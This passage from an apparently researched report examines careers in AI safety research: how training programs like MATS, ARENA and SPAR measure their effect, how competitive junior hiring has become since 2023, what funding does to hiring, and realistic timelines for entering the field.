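Near-miss comparisons are also weak evidence of a program's effect on its best participants. A commenter on the audit who has rated hundreds of applicants for courses like ML4Good's estimated that the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth person with the sixteenth would miss the program's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program's effect may be largest near the cutoff.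 Neither has data on this, and the pattern could easily differ between a bootcamp for newcomers and a fellowship with a famous mentor.

A lottery would give even stronger evidence. A program could identify 40 applicants it considers about equally good and draw names to fill its last 20 places. Chance alone would decide who got in, so those admitted would have no systematic head start over those turned away. The lottery would still need to include enough people to give a precise answer.

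Kidd opposes randomizing admissions at MATS. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and good mentors are scarcer than good applicants, so MATS can't risk annoying them. Kidd also expects transformative AI within a few years, and a cohort's most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections have some force against assigning every place by lottery, but much less against choosing at random between two applicants whom a mentor would be equally happy to supervise. They hardly apply to a study of past applicants.

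None of the 17 audited programs has published a study comparing its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected, or one that used a lottery to decide admission. ML4Good aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort. The closest examples of such studies come from outside AI safety.

Impact Academy compared the fellows in Future Academy, which covered effective altruism in general, with the 30 best rejected applicants who weren't already heavily involved in it. Among the fellows, 92% said they had changed their careers to do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants who replied. Publishing only the 92% would have made the program seem far more effective than the 21-point difference suggests. That difference is uncertain because only 14 of the 30 applicants replied, despite the offer of a $20 gift card. Ten of them reported a change, so the rate for all 30 could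 be anywhere from 33% to 87%. If the fellows' figure is accurate, the difference could be as small as 5 points or as large as 59. Some of it may also reflect selection, because the comparison included all the fellows, even the strongest.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection, went further and ran two preregistered randomized trials, one of them on a nine-week online course. The trials show that a small organization can randomize, but *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* warns that methodological difficulties still prevent very conclusive answers.

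Publishing the plan first would matter for a near-miss study too. Another commenter on the audit pointed out that a program could analyze its own records privately and release the results only if it liked them. Deciding in advance which outcomes to measure would prevent this, especially if the person who decides whether each job counts doesn't know who attended the program.

### When one graduate's job is another candidate's loss

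A program can help its graduates without adding anyone to the field. If there are ten research jobs and training helps graduates win five of them, five other candidates miss out and there are still ten researchers. Employers gain only if the graduates are better than the people they displaced, or start work sooner.

Displacement can also distort a near-miss comparison. Suppose ten fellows and ten near misses compete for ten jobs, and each group would get five without the program. With the program, the fellows get seven and the near misses get three. The groups' placement rates then differ by 40 percentage points, but the program raised the fellows' rate by only 20 points and added no researchers.

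The number of jobs isn't fixed, though, because some graduates start organizations. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without it, and Jesse Hoogland, of the research organization Timaeus, thought MATS had probably brought Timaeus's research agenda forward by more than a year. If 30 extra people from a cohort get jobs but 20 of them displace someone equally good, the net gain is 10 researchers. One founder who creates 15 new posts would add more.

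AI Safety Camp also lists two of Apollo's founders among its alumni. If both programs were necessary for Apollo to exist, each can truthfully take credit for it, but adding their claims would count Apollo twice. New organizations may also compete with existing ones for the same grants, in which case some of the jobs they create replace jobs elsewhere.

Graduates can also bring in money from outside the field. According to Arb Research, projects that grew out of AI Safety Camp raised about $600,000 in outside grants, and new researchers may also find support from governments, universities or companies. Arb doesn't know whether AI safety is mainly short of people or money. If it's mainly short of money, training more researchers won't advance the field much. Holton, who led the assessment, guessed that producing new researchers was worth more than giving established ones extra funding, but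 that guess dates from 2024.

Some jobs would also stay unfilled without the right candidate, particularly if they need an unusual combination of skills. An employer with no fixed number of places may create a job for someone impressive. Kidd has argued that safety organizations struggle to grow even when they have extra money, and that without programs like MATS many junior researchers would be living on grants and hoping for a reply from a mentor. Programs also save employers time, even if the same number of people end up with jobs, because a fellowship gives employers months of evidence about a candidate.

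Employers know more about displacement than graduates do. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. If they would have hired someone just as good, the graduate probably displaced that person, but if the post would have stayed empty for six months, the program may have added half a year of research. None of the 17 programs has published answers to these questions. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that reported 15 cases in which an organization hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

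## Has it become harder for junior researchers to get hired since 2023?

It has probably become harder to get a first research job in AI safety since 2023, mainly because many more people now train for one. Employers also seem to want more independence in new hires than they did in 2024, although the evidence comes from interviews, not hiring records. There is no good evidence that there are fewer entry-level jobs now, but they were already rare in 2023.

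### More jobs and even more candidates

About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. These totals add up rough staff estimates for organizations known for safety work, so they miss many academics and Chinese groups. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation put the number of AI safety researchers at "a few thousand", but they may have used a broader definition that includes policy researchers. If the lower figures are about right, the field added only about 100 technical posts a year across all levels of seniority.

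Job advertisements grew too. 80,000 Hours runs a job board that many people in the field use, and its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Most of the growth came during 2023, and the number then leveled off until January 2025, when it reached a new record.

The growth seems to have continued after that. Weronika Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyzed postings on the same job board from the three years to March 2026. If the monthly averages for 2023 and 2024 count the same kinds of jobs as her analysis, about 1,800 of the postings date from January 2025 or later, or roughly 125 a month. Some of the increase may be due to 80,000 Hours getting better at finding jobs to list.

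Many more people are in training than there are research jobs advertised. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Kairos and Constellation give the same range, so this may be a single estimate. 80,000 Hours marked 1,571 of the 3,654 postings as needing research skills, or about 520 a year. That would be four or five new fellows for every research job advertised, including senior jobs and jobs in policy research.

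The true ratio could be higher or lower. Many fellows are students or part-time participants who don't want a job yet, and some will do a second fellowship first. Employers fill some posts without advertising them, and one advertisement can lead to several hires. But fellows also compete with earlier fellows who are still looking, and with engineers and new doctoral graduates who never did a fellowship.

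Competition can rise even when employers are hiring more people. Suppose 200 people compete for 50 junior research posts in one year, and 800 compete for 100 posts three years later. Employers are hiring twice as many juniors, but a candidate's average chance of getting a first research job has fallen from 25% to 12.5%. A research lead's report of record junior hiring could therefore be accurate even if newcomers are finding the search harder than ever.

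The table shows how several measures have changed. None of them isolates junior research jobs.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on technical AI safety | About 300 in 2022 | About 600 in 2025 | Doubled |
| AI-related jobs on the 80,000 Hours board | 63 a month in 2023 | 105 a month in 2024 | Up 67% |
| Research fellows in a MATS summer cohort | 60 in 2023 | 120 in 2026 | Doubled |
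| Applications to one round of SPAR | 2,400 | 6,000 six months later, in 2026 | Up 150% |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants | $40 million in 2024 | Over $130 million expected in 2025 | More than tripled |

The SPAR figures come from Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs the program. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round. It says many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly. Applicants told Kairos that recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had made them interested in AI safety. Since SPAR is often an early step, many of these people won't look for research jobs until 2027 or later.

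### How many people apply for each post

As with training programs, the number of applications is a poor measure of competition for jobs. If the 800 people in the example above each apply for 10 jobs, the 100 posts get an average of 80 applications. If each person applies for 20 jobs, the average doubles to 160, but nobody's chance of finding work changes.

The number of qualified applicants is more informative than the total. Kairos and Constellation report that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Openings for program managers, organizers and other generalists often get hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from qualified people. Kairos and Constellation base this on their own hiring, anecdotes from organizations they know, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

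That is strong evidence that research hiring was competitive in 2026, but there is no comparable figure for 2023. Large applicant pools aren't new. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on several causes, looked back at its hiring since 2020 and found no real trend, though it had the impression that highly qualified applicants were becoming more common. It regularly received more than 60 applications for each non-management offer.

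For its *Half-year update* (2026), 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations and found that its job board was sending them more low-quality candidates than in 2024. But their median satisfaction with the board stayed at 8 out of 10, so the extra weak candidates don't seem to have made it much less useful. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates came from the board.

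The best-prepared candidates have probably improved as well. MATS (2025) reports that its fellows' mentor ratings, coding scores and placements have risen consistently since 2022, but gives no numbers for this. A junior researcher who would have stood out in 2023 may therefore stand out less now, even if employers' standards haven't changed.

### What employers wanted in 2024

The most useful early evidence on employers' standards is MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others, promising them anonymity. The paper summarizes their views without counting how many people held each one.

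MATS sorted researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** develop new research directions by linking theory with experiments.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next ones.
- **Amplifiers** understand the research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

What employers wanted depended on their size. (A "scaling lab" is a company that builds frontier models.)

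| Type of organization | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at scaling labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to funders | Iterators | Connectors |

This was fairly good news for junior researchers with strong practical skills. Small organizations wanted Iterators with some experience, but not necessarily a lot, and MATS thought that even inexperienced ones could contribute to a team with many experiments to run. The scaling labs also had long backlogs of experiments, but they preferred experienced people and set a very high bar for software engineering in almost every role, because a weaker programmer could easily get lost in their huge codebases.

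Junior researchers who mainly wanted to develop their own theories had much worse prospects. Most small organizations existed to pursue their founder's ideas and had little use for someone with a different vision. MATS saw many aspiring Connectors among its applicants but few employers who wanted to hire them. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

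Even among the Iterators, almost all had already proved themselves in another field, often as engineers, and people hired from outside AI safety could still need six months or more of training. So the bar for junior researchers was already high in 2024.

A reader pointed out that asking existing employers what they need can overlook people who could start valuable new organizations, because established ones might have little demand for them. This matters for estimating the field's needs, but much less for a junior researcher who wants paid work soon.

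### What employers have wanted since 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical safety. He found that organizations still wanted Iterators but had become "hyper-selective" because they had too few senior supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the work suffers. Employers therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision, contribute immediately and, ideally, set their own research agenda.

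Employers trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than interviews, credentials or even publications. A strong reference from a researcher they knew, who could compare the candidate with others in the field, was the next best evidence. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. This gives people who have done a fellowship with a well-known mentor a large advantage over equally able candidates who have no contacts.

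Some employers told Teichman that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could screen four or five times as many people.

At frontier AI companies, some safety staff research new methods, while others build those methods into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman found that companies mostly fill the product jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the internal systems, so these jobs are mostly closed to fellows. External candidates have a better chance at the research jobs, particularly if they have a specialty such as evaluations.

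BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar preferences among other employers. Hiring managers said they struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They didn't insist on years in AI safety, and a few impressive projects could substitute for long professional experience. But BlueDot's composite profile of a research lead is a recognized expert with publications, collaborations and a strong network, and very few junior researchers fit that description.

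In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), leaders of 38 organizations were more encouraging about most kinds of work. Several said that, except in technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a short course or fellowship to become employable in AI safety. They also urged applicants to publish their work so that employers can see what they can do. The people they found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew the field; they didn't list junior technical researchers.

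Employers' standards have likely risen moderately. Their emphasis on independence seems to have grown between MATS's 2024 and 2025 interviews, and Teichman gives a plausible reason for it. But the comparison is too loose to prove a sharp rise. MATS doesn't appear to have interviewed the same people in both years, and it did not measure the experience of actual hires in either year. Employers in almost any field would like new staff who need no training, so this preference alone doesn't show that standards have risen. MATS and BlueDot also have interests of their own, since MATS runs fellowships and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its course.

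### Are there fewer posts for beginners?

Very few advertised AI safety jobs are open to beginners. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), from the website AIS Hiring Snapshot, covers all 69 jobs listed in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. A job counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "junior", "intern" or "fellow", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had senior titles, such as director or head of a team. The early-career share was similar at Anthropic, which the website analyzed separately because most of its jobs aren't in safety.

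The 6% could be too low. Almost half of the jobs had neither a junior nor a senior title, and only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. A strong MATS graduate might well get a research engineer job that lists neither a level nor a minimum. The sample also includes jobs outside research, such as chief of staff, so the share of research jobs open to beginners could be higher or lower.

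The 2026 figure is consistent with no change since 2023 and 2024, because the two sources classify jobs differently. Junior and mid-career posts made up most of the 80,000 Hours board in those years and grew the most, but 80,000 Hours defines "junior" as one to four years of experience. A job that requires three years is therefore junior by that definition, but AIS Hiring Snapshot would classify it as closed to beginners. 80,000 Hours also had a separate entry-level category, and it found few such jobs in 2023 and 2024.

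To show a decline, researchers would have to define jobs open to beginners the same way and compare the same organizations in both years. If the share of such jobs fell, their number wouldn't necessarily fall too. If 10% of 60 advertised jobs were open to beginners in one year and 6% of 120 were three years later, the number would have risen from six to about seven.

Fellowships may have taken over some of the training that entry-level jobs provide in other fields. In many professions, employers hire graduates and pay for a year or two of learning, but in AI safety much of that learning happens in fellowships that grantmakers fund. Kairos and Constellation describe a typical research career as a BlueDot course, then ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and then a job as a junior researcher. Not everyone takes every step, but a "junior" job at the end of that sequence is not meant for beginners.

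The skills listed in job postings also favor people with more than one specialty. Żurek found that almost half of the postings that required software engineering also required research. At AI companies, 49% of postings called for information security, 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. These figures can't show whether requirements became stricter, because 80,000 Hours introduced and changed some of its skill labels over the years and the published totals combine all three years.

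### From FTX's collapse to abundant funding

Funding was a serious problem at the start of this period. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had quickly become an important funder of AI safety. When the exchange collapsed in November 2022, the fund stopped making grants and couldn't honor many it had already promised. New researchers were especially vulnerable because many relied on personal grants until they found an employer. It isn't clear how many of them left the field as a result.

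Funding still limited junior hiring in 2024. According to the MATS interviews, organizations with fewer than 10 staff were generally short of money, and these were the employers most open to people with only some experience. Funders of independent researchers said they already had plenty of talented applicants. They preferred proposals that extended a few established research directions, which made it harder for newcomers with unusual ideas to get grants.

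The shortage then eased considerably. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported in a hiring notice that its technical AI safety team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. In 2026, it planned to allocate about $1 billion across AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic biological risks. That total covers far more than technical research, so it can't be compared directly with the $130 million.

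Grantmakers now say they have too few people to assess projects. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this kind of grantmaking. Some good projects may therefore go unfunded even though the money exists, especially projects of a kind Coefficient Giving doesn't support.

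New funding creates research jobs slowly because someone has to propose a project or expand an organization, a grantmaker has to approve it, and the organization has to find managers before it can take on many junior staff. Training programs can often expand faster. Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, partly to enlarge SPAR and support more university groups. Kairos will also use the money to start new organizations, which may eventually hire researchers, but in the short run the grant will probably add more job candidates than research jobs.

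### Do AI agents replace junior researchers or help them?

AI agents can now write code and run experiments, tasks that research teams have traditionally given to junior staff. Some teams at frontier AI companies told Teichman that the way they worked had completely changed in three years. They were moving toward agents that build entire software features on their own.

Senior engineers benefited more from these tools than junior ones did. They could see when an agent had designed something badly and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Teichman therefore argues that automation may raise the standard for human researchers. The organizations he interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about what to investigate. Most of the technical organizations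 also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

These are forecasts, and they haven't clearly come true yet. At the time of the interviews, employers still strongly preferred Iterators. In 2024, interviewees did not agree on how hiring needs would change. When a reader later asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound. AI companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly wanted them to have excellent research judgment too.

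Żurek also expects the need for junior researchers to fall. That isn't independent confirmation, because Żurek's argument relies heavily on Teichman's interviews.

Whether a team should hire a junior researcher who uses AI agents depends largely on how much checking the work needs. Suppose a senior researcher has four spare hours a week. Without agents, they can spend those hours supervising a junior colleague who completes one experiment. With agents, they can complete two experiments alone in the same time. Hiring a junior colleague who also uses agents still makes sense if that person completes three experiments with four hours of supervision. But if the senior researcher needs eight hours to find the mistakes in those three experiments, the team completes only 1.5 experiments per four hours of the senior researcher's time, fewer than the two they could complete alone.

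The example leaves out salaries and what the junior researcher learns. Work that takes eight hours to check at first might take two after the junior has had a year of practice. Employers who expect AI agents to improve faster than people may not want to wait that long. But if every employer stops training juniors, the field will have a shortage of senior researchers later, unless AI systems can do their work too.

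Kairos has evidence that some newcomers are becoming useful sooner. In 2024, it expected the most talented people in its programs to need one to three years to make a real contribution, and it now expects five to nine months. These estimates cover only perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants, a group Kairos says is hard to define precisely. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs, rather than to AI tools. The change is therefore evidence against the idea that early-career people are no longer worth training, though it doesn't show that AI agents help junior researchers.

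Kairos and Constellation think AI may automate safety research earlier than most other kinds of work. They also believe that each additional researcher already contributes less than before, especially outside the most talented tenth. They made these claims in an article announcing a program for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the limits of research careers. But Kairos also runs SPAR, so it would gain little from exaggerating those limits.

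### Are good candidates still scarce?

Many employers say they can't find enough good people, even though many trained people can't find jobs. Thomas-Walters argues that the field is least likely to be short of junior researchers, since thousands of people are finishing fellowships while senior mentors, operators and grantmakers are scarce. If so, many program graduates who get hired may be displacing similar candidates.

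The opposing view is that most applicants aren't good enough and the best ones are still rare. Żurek found that many fellowships reject most applicants and still accept fewer people than they have room for. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, and Żurek thinks the field loses many capable people this way. But programs probably wouldn't leave funded places empty if they saw a large surplus of excellent candidates.

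Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of a good candidate. Suppose 200 people apply for a research job. Thirty could do it well with weekly guidance, and two could do it with almost none. An employer with a manager free to give that guidance has 30 good candidates, while one whose managers are already busy has two and will complain of a talent shortage.

Considerable evidence suggests that a shortage of managers limited hiring even before the recent growth in fellowships. In a discussion of the 2024 interviews, one MATS interviewer said that many interviewees had wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. The interviewer thought each research agenda could probably employ more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. One new manager would make room for 5 to 10 more researchers.

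A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were its most important hires at that time. The team had struggled to find people who had managed technical work, enjoyed managing and believed in its research. It also badly needed research engineers, and said that one of its best-known papers would have been impossible without them. The number of openings for junior applicants therefore depended partly on whether the team could hire managers.

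Teichman found that some large organizations had enough supervisors to grow but couldn't get approval for more positions, so a shortage of managers isn't the only obstacle to hiring. A shortage of willing mentors doesn't fully explain the difficulty either, because MATS, the leading program, apparently has more than it can use. It accepted only 27% of prospective mentors for its winter 2025–26 program, down from 100% in summer 2022. However, many of those it turned down may have been less suitable, and supervising a fellow for three months takes much less commitment than managing an employee for years.

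Employers can increase their capacity by separating management from research leadership, since, as Żurek points out, a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. The MATS interviewer said that Google DeepMind and several growing organizations had already made management jobs easier to fill, in DeepMind's case by having people managers as well as research leads. Organizations also fill management jobs by promoting researchers who have worked there for more than a year. Junior researchers hired now could therefore supervise later ones, but this won't help current job seekers for at least a year or two.

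## How long does entry take, and does the one-to-two-year path still hold?

One to two years is still realistic for experienced software engineers who succeed in moving into alignment research. People with machine learning doctorates can be faster, while new bachelor's graduates will probably need two to three years to get a salaried research job. These estimates come from adding up the length of each step, because no training program has published how long its graduates wait for a first paid role.

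### Where the estimate comes from

None of the best-known career guides gives one to two years as the time it takes to get a paid alignment research job. They contain several estimates, some shorter and some longer, for periods with different start and end points.

The closest match is *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022). Its author, a student who planned to become a research engineer, divided the necessary skills into seven levels, from the arguments about AI risk and basic Python to reproducing research papers and running original experiments. Each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours by the author's "very rough estimate", so all seven would take at least 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at 10 hours a week.

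The author thought people were employable after the sixth level. Reaching it takes 600 to 1,200 hours, or about 14 to 28 months at the same pace, which is close to one to two years. But this estimate only covers gaining the skills, and the job search may come afterwards. The estimate also depends heavily on how much free time someone has. Someone who studied 40 hours a week would finish the six levels in 15 to 30 weeks.

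The hour estimates could be too low. The sixth level involves reproducing the main results of at least five papers, which leaves 20 to 40 hours for each. A commenter pointed to a DeepMind notice that invited people to get in touch if they could reproduce a typical paper in "a few hundred hours". At 100 hours a paper, this level alone would take 500 hours, or almost a year of part-time study.

80,000 Hours has published several estimates of how long entry takes, including one in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) for software engineers good enough to pass a Google interview. Some safety teams didn't require machine-learning experience, so these engineers could apply immediately. For other jobs, they needed a few months of study, including at least 200 hours of building and debugging machine-learning programs after learning the basics.

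80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a later career review, gives a much wider range. Exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields "sometimes in less than a year", while others may need several years to build their skills. The review does mention "a year or two", but as time spent working as a research assistant to get into a doctoral program.

The one to three years in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey of leaders refers to experience people should already have, rather than how long entry takes, and it doesn't apply to technical research.

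*How to be an AI safety research engineer* gives an estimate of "about a year" for learning and job hunting together, depending on the reader's background. Most of the other estimates leave out the job search. The author offers this as personal advice, without data on how long other people took.

| Source | Intended for | Estimate | What counts as the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* | Beginners studying alone | 16–32 months at 10 hours a week | Ability to run original experiments |
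| 80,000 Hours, 2018 guide | Strong software engineers | A few months, or no preparation | Readiness to apply |
| 80,000 Hours, career review | Exceptional people from quantitative fields | Sometimes less than a year | Moving into AI safety |
| 80,000 Hours, career review | People who need to build skills | Possibly several years | Readiness to apply |
| 80,000 Hours, career review | Future doctoral students | A year or two as a research assistant | A doctoral place |
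| *How to be an AI safety research engineer* | Aspiring research engineers | About a year | A job |

One to two years would once have seemed quick. *AI safety researcher career review*, an older guide, describes a doctorate in machine learning as the usual first step, and 80,000 Hours estimates that a doctorate takes four to six years. The shorter estimates became more plausible as safety teams started hiring engineers to run experiments, but a doctorate is still the normal preparation for leading research.

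### What programs know about waiting times

Most programs record what graduates are doing on a particular date, not when they started. The closest we have to data on waiting times is the status of a few groups within months of a program.

Six people finished ARENA's eighth round with jobs lined up, but they already had their offers when it began, so their cases don't show how long graduates wait for work. Of the other 20, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying and five planned to apply later. ARENA hasn't reported how long those 19 people waited.

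The sixth round was similar, with ARENA reporting that 4 of 27 participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work within four months. That count included people continuing in work they already had.

MATS followed one group for longer. It found three people unemployed after the 2024 extension, more than eight months after the main program, although they had research funding for part of that time. MATS also mentions several people who were between positions or doing independent research while looking for a permanent job, so probably more than three were still waiting for stable work.

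A survey taken months after a program can show who has a job without showing how long anyone waited for one. Suppose three graduates answer a survey 18 months after their program. One started a research job in month 2 and another in month 17, and both count as employed. The third started in month 3 but counts as unemployed because the contract ended in month 14. The survey would show that two of the three have jobs, which isn't enough to work out that they waited 2, 17 and 3 months.

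The large MATS surveys don't show how long graduates took to find work. Richards's write-up of the 2024 alumni survey gives the share of people who had accepted a job offer since MATS, but not the dates. The 2025 survey covered current employers. The 80% placement figure that MATS advertises would be the same whether those graduates all found work within a month or all took a year.

To measure the wait, a program would need the date each graduate finished the program and the date they started their first paid research role. For graduates still looking, it would record the last date it knew they had no such role.

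### Why recent graduates distort the figures

People who are still looking can't be counted as failures, because some will find jobs after the data end. Statisticians call this censoring.

Suppose two cohorts have 50 graduates each, and 20 people in each cohort found research jobs within six months of finishing. The older cohort finished a year ago, and 15 of its remaining 30 members found jobs in the second six months. The newer cohort finished six months ago, so nobody knows yet how many of its remaining 30 members will find jobs in that period.

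| | Older cohort | Newer cohort | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found a job by month 6 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found a job in months 7–12 | 15 | Not yet known | At least 15 |

A simple count gives 55 jobs for 100 graduates, or 55%. This is too low as an estimate for month 12, because it leaves out any jobs the newer cohort's 30 job seekers find in the next six months.

A better method treats the two periods separately. After six months, 60% of all graduates were still looking. Half of the people we can follow beyond that point had found jobs by month 12. If the cohorts are alike, the share still looking at month 12 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and the placement rate is:

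1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, or 70%

This is a small example of the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

The assumption that the cohorts are alike matters, and it may well be false if research jobs are getting harder to find. If only six of the newer cohort's 30 job seekers find one by month 12, the combined rate for both cohorts will be 61%. Without any assumption about those 30, the combined rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%.

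Censoring also makes the average wait look too short. Suppose people who found jobs in the first six months waited three months on average, and those who found them later waited nine. The average for the 55 people with jobs is 4.6 months. If 15 more people from the newer cohort find jobs after nine months, the average rises to 5.6 months, which still leaves out the 30 people who haven't found a job within a year. The median is more useful because it can include everyone. Since 40% have jobs by month 6 and an estimated 70% by month 12, the median wait for all graduates is between six and twelve months.

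Some graduates also stop looking for work. If someone starts a doctorate in month 4 and the program treats them like anyone else it can no longer follow, the estimate assumes they would have found a job at the same rate as those who kept searching. Reporting leaving the search as a separate outcome would be clearer.

### Timelines for three starting points

The timelines below assume that each person wants a salaried research job and gets into MATS on the first attempt. MATS's winter 2027 schedule has about four and a half months between the application deadline and the first day, then two and a half months of research. The extension adds at least six months after a two-week break.

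The engineer studies for 200 hours while keeping a full-time job. The doctoral graduate already knows machine learning and needs only a month to read about alignment and prepare applications. The bachelor's graduate studies full-time for about 1,050 hours, the middle of the range in *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*. They then take ARENA's course before applying to MATS.

| Step, in months | Software engineer | Doctoral graduate | Bachelor's graduate | Basis |
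|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 5 | 1 | 6 | Engineer: 80,000 Hours' minimum, at 10 hours a week. Doctoral graduate: assumption. Bachelor's graduate: guide's hours, at 40 a week |
| ARENA, from deadline to last day | — | — | 3.5 | ARENA's dates for its eighth round |
| Wait for MATS | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Winter 2027 dates |
| MATS | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Winter 2027 dates |
| Job search after the last program | 3 | 3 | 3 | Assumption |
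| **First stipend** | **9.5** | **5.5** | **14** | Start of MATS |
| **Salaried job without an extension** | **15** | **11** | **19.5** | Sum |
| **Salaried job after a six-month extension** | **21.5** | **17.5** | **26** | Sum, with 6.5 months added |
| **The same, after one rejection by MATS** | **25.5** | **21.5** | **30** | Four more months |

The job search is the least certain step. Hiring at Google DeepMind's safety team usually takes at least a couple of months, so a three-month search leaves little time to try again after a rejection. But fellows can look for work during an extension, and someone who finds a job by the end of it would cut those three months from the total. About three quarters of MATS fellows take an extension, so the longer totals are more typical.

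The bachelor's graduate could also save time by studying during the 11 weeks or so between the application deadline and the start of ARENA's eighth round. The course itself may replace some of that study. ARENA's participants estimated that learning its material on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five on the course. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn it at all.

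AI tools may have shortened preparation since the older guides appeared, but perhaps not by much for people who apply to programs. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* points out that researchers now write code with language models all the time, but many interviews still require candidates to write good code without them.

MATS now has three cohorts a year, so if they are evenly spaced, one rejection adds about four months for an applicant who joins the next cohort. Missing the next deadline as well would make the delay eight months. ARENA's last two courses began about five months apart, so the bachelor's graduate would need about 35 months if each program rejected them once.

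Many people can expect more than one rejection. MATS turns away more than 90% of applicants, and ARENA's eighth round received 571 applications for about 30 places. Someone who has a 50% chance each time and keeps applying will be rejected once, on average, before getting in. With a 20% chance, the average is four rejections, which adds 16 months at MATS's current pace. Applying to several programs at once can shorten this considerably, because a rejection causes no delay if another program starting that season accepts the applicant.

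Applying straight for a job avoids most of these delays. With the same assumed preparation times and a three-month search, the engineer would need eight months and the doctoral graduate four. Anthropic's fellowship is another relatively quick route. If it takes eight months from application to a job there, the engineer would need 13 months in total and the doctoral graduate nine. However, few applicants get in, and most past fellows haven't joined the company.

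### Quick and slow careers

Daniel Ziegler is the best-known example of a quick entry. In January 2018 he was a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, what to study, and spent about six weeks working full-time on reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and programmed several of the main algorithms themselves, spending 2 to 10 days on each. Ziegler then interviewed at OpenAI and joined the safety team.

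80,000 Hours contrasts these six weeks with a doctorate that might have taken Ziegler six years, but the six weeks don't include the years in which he became a strong programmer. The head of the team he wanted to join also advised him, so he could study exactly what that team needed. 80,000 Hours told other engineers to contact teams too, but a team that gets hundreds of such emails can't advise everyone.

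Catherine Olsson took another unusual route, leaving a doctorate in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain. Chris Olah, who later led interpretability research at Anthropic, had no undergraduate degree when he got an internship at Google Brain. Their careers show that employers have made exceptions to formal requirements, but not how often.

*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a slower transition than its writer expected. At the start of 2022, the writer had several years of experience as a senior software developer and planned to spend about six months preparing for a research engineer job at an AI company. They completed a machine-learning safety bootcamp with a stipend, but that year the war between Russia and Ukraine began and they emigrated. They also found reading research in English slow, and spent too much time on theory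 when engineering suited them better.

In 2023, the same developer spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on a project that began at AI Safety Camp. The project led to a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but they later thought the team should have published earlier and moved on. They also took part in MATS and ARENA. In 2024 they were still working independently, two years after a move they had expected to take six months.

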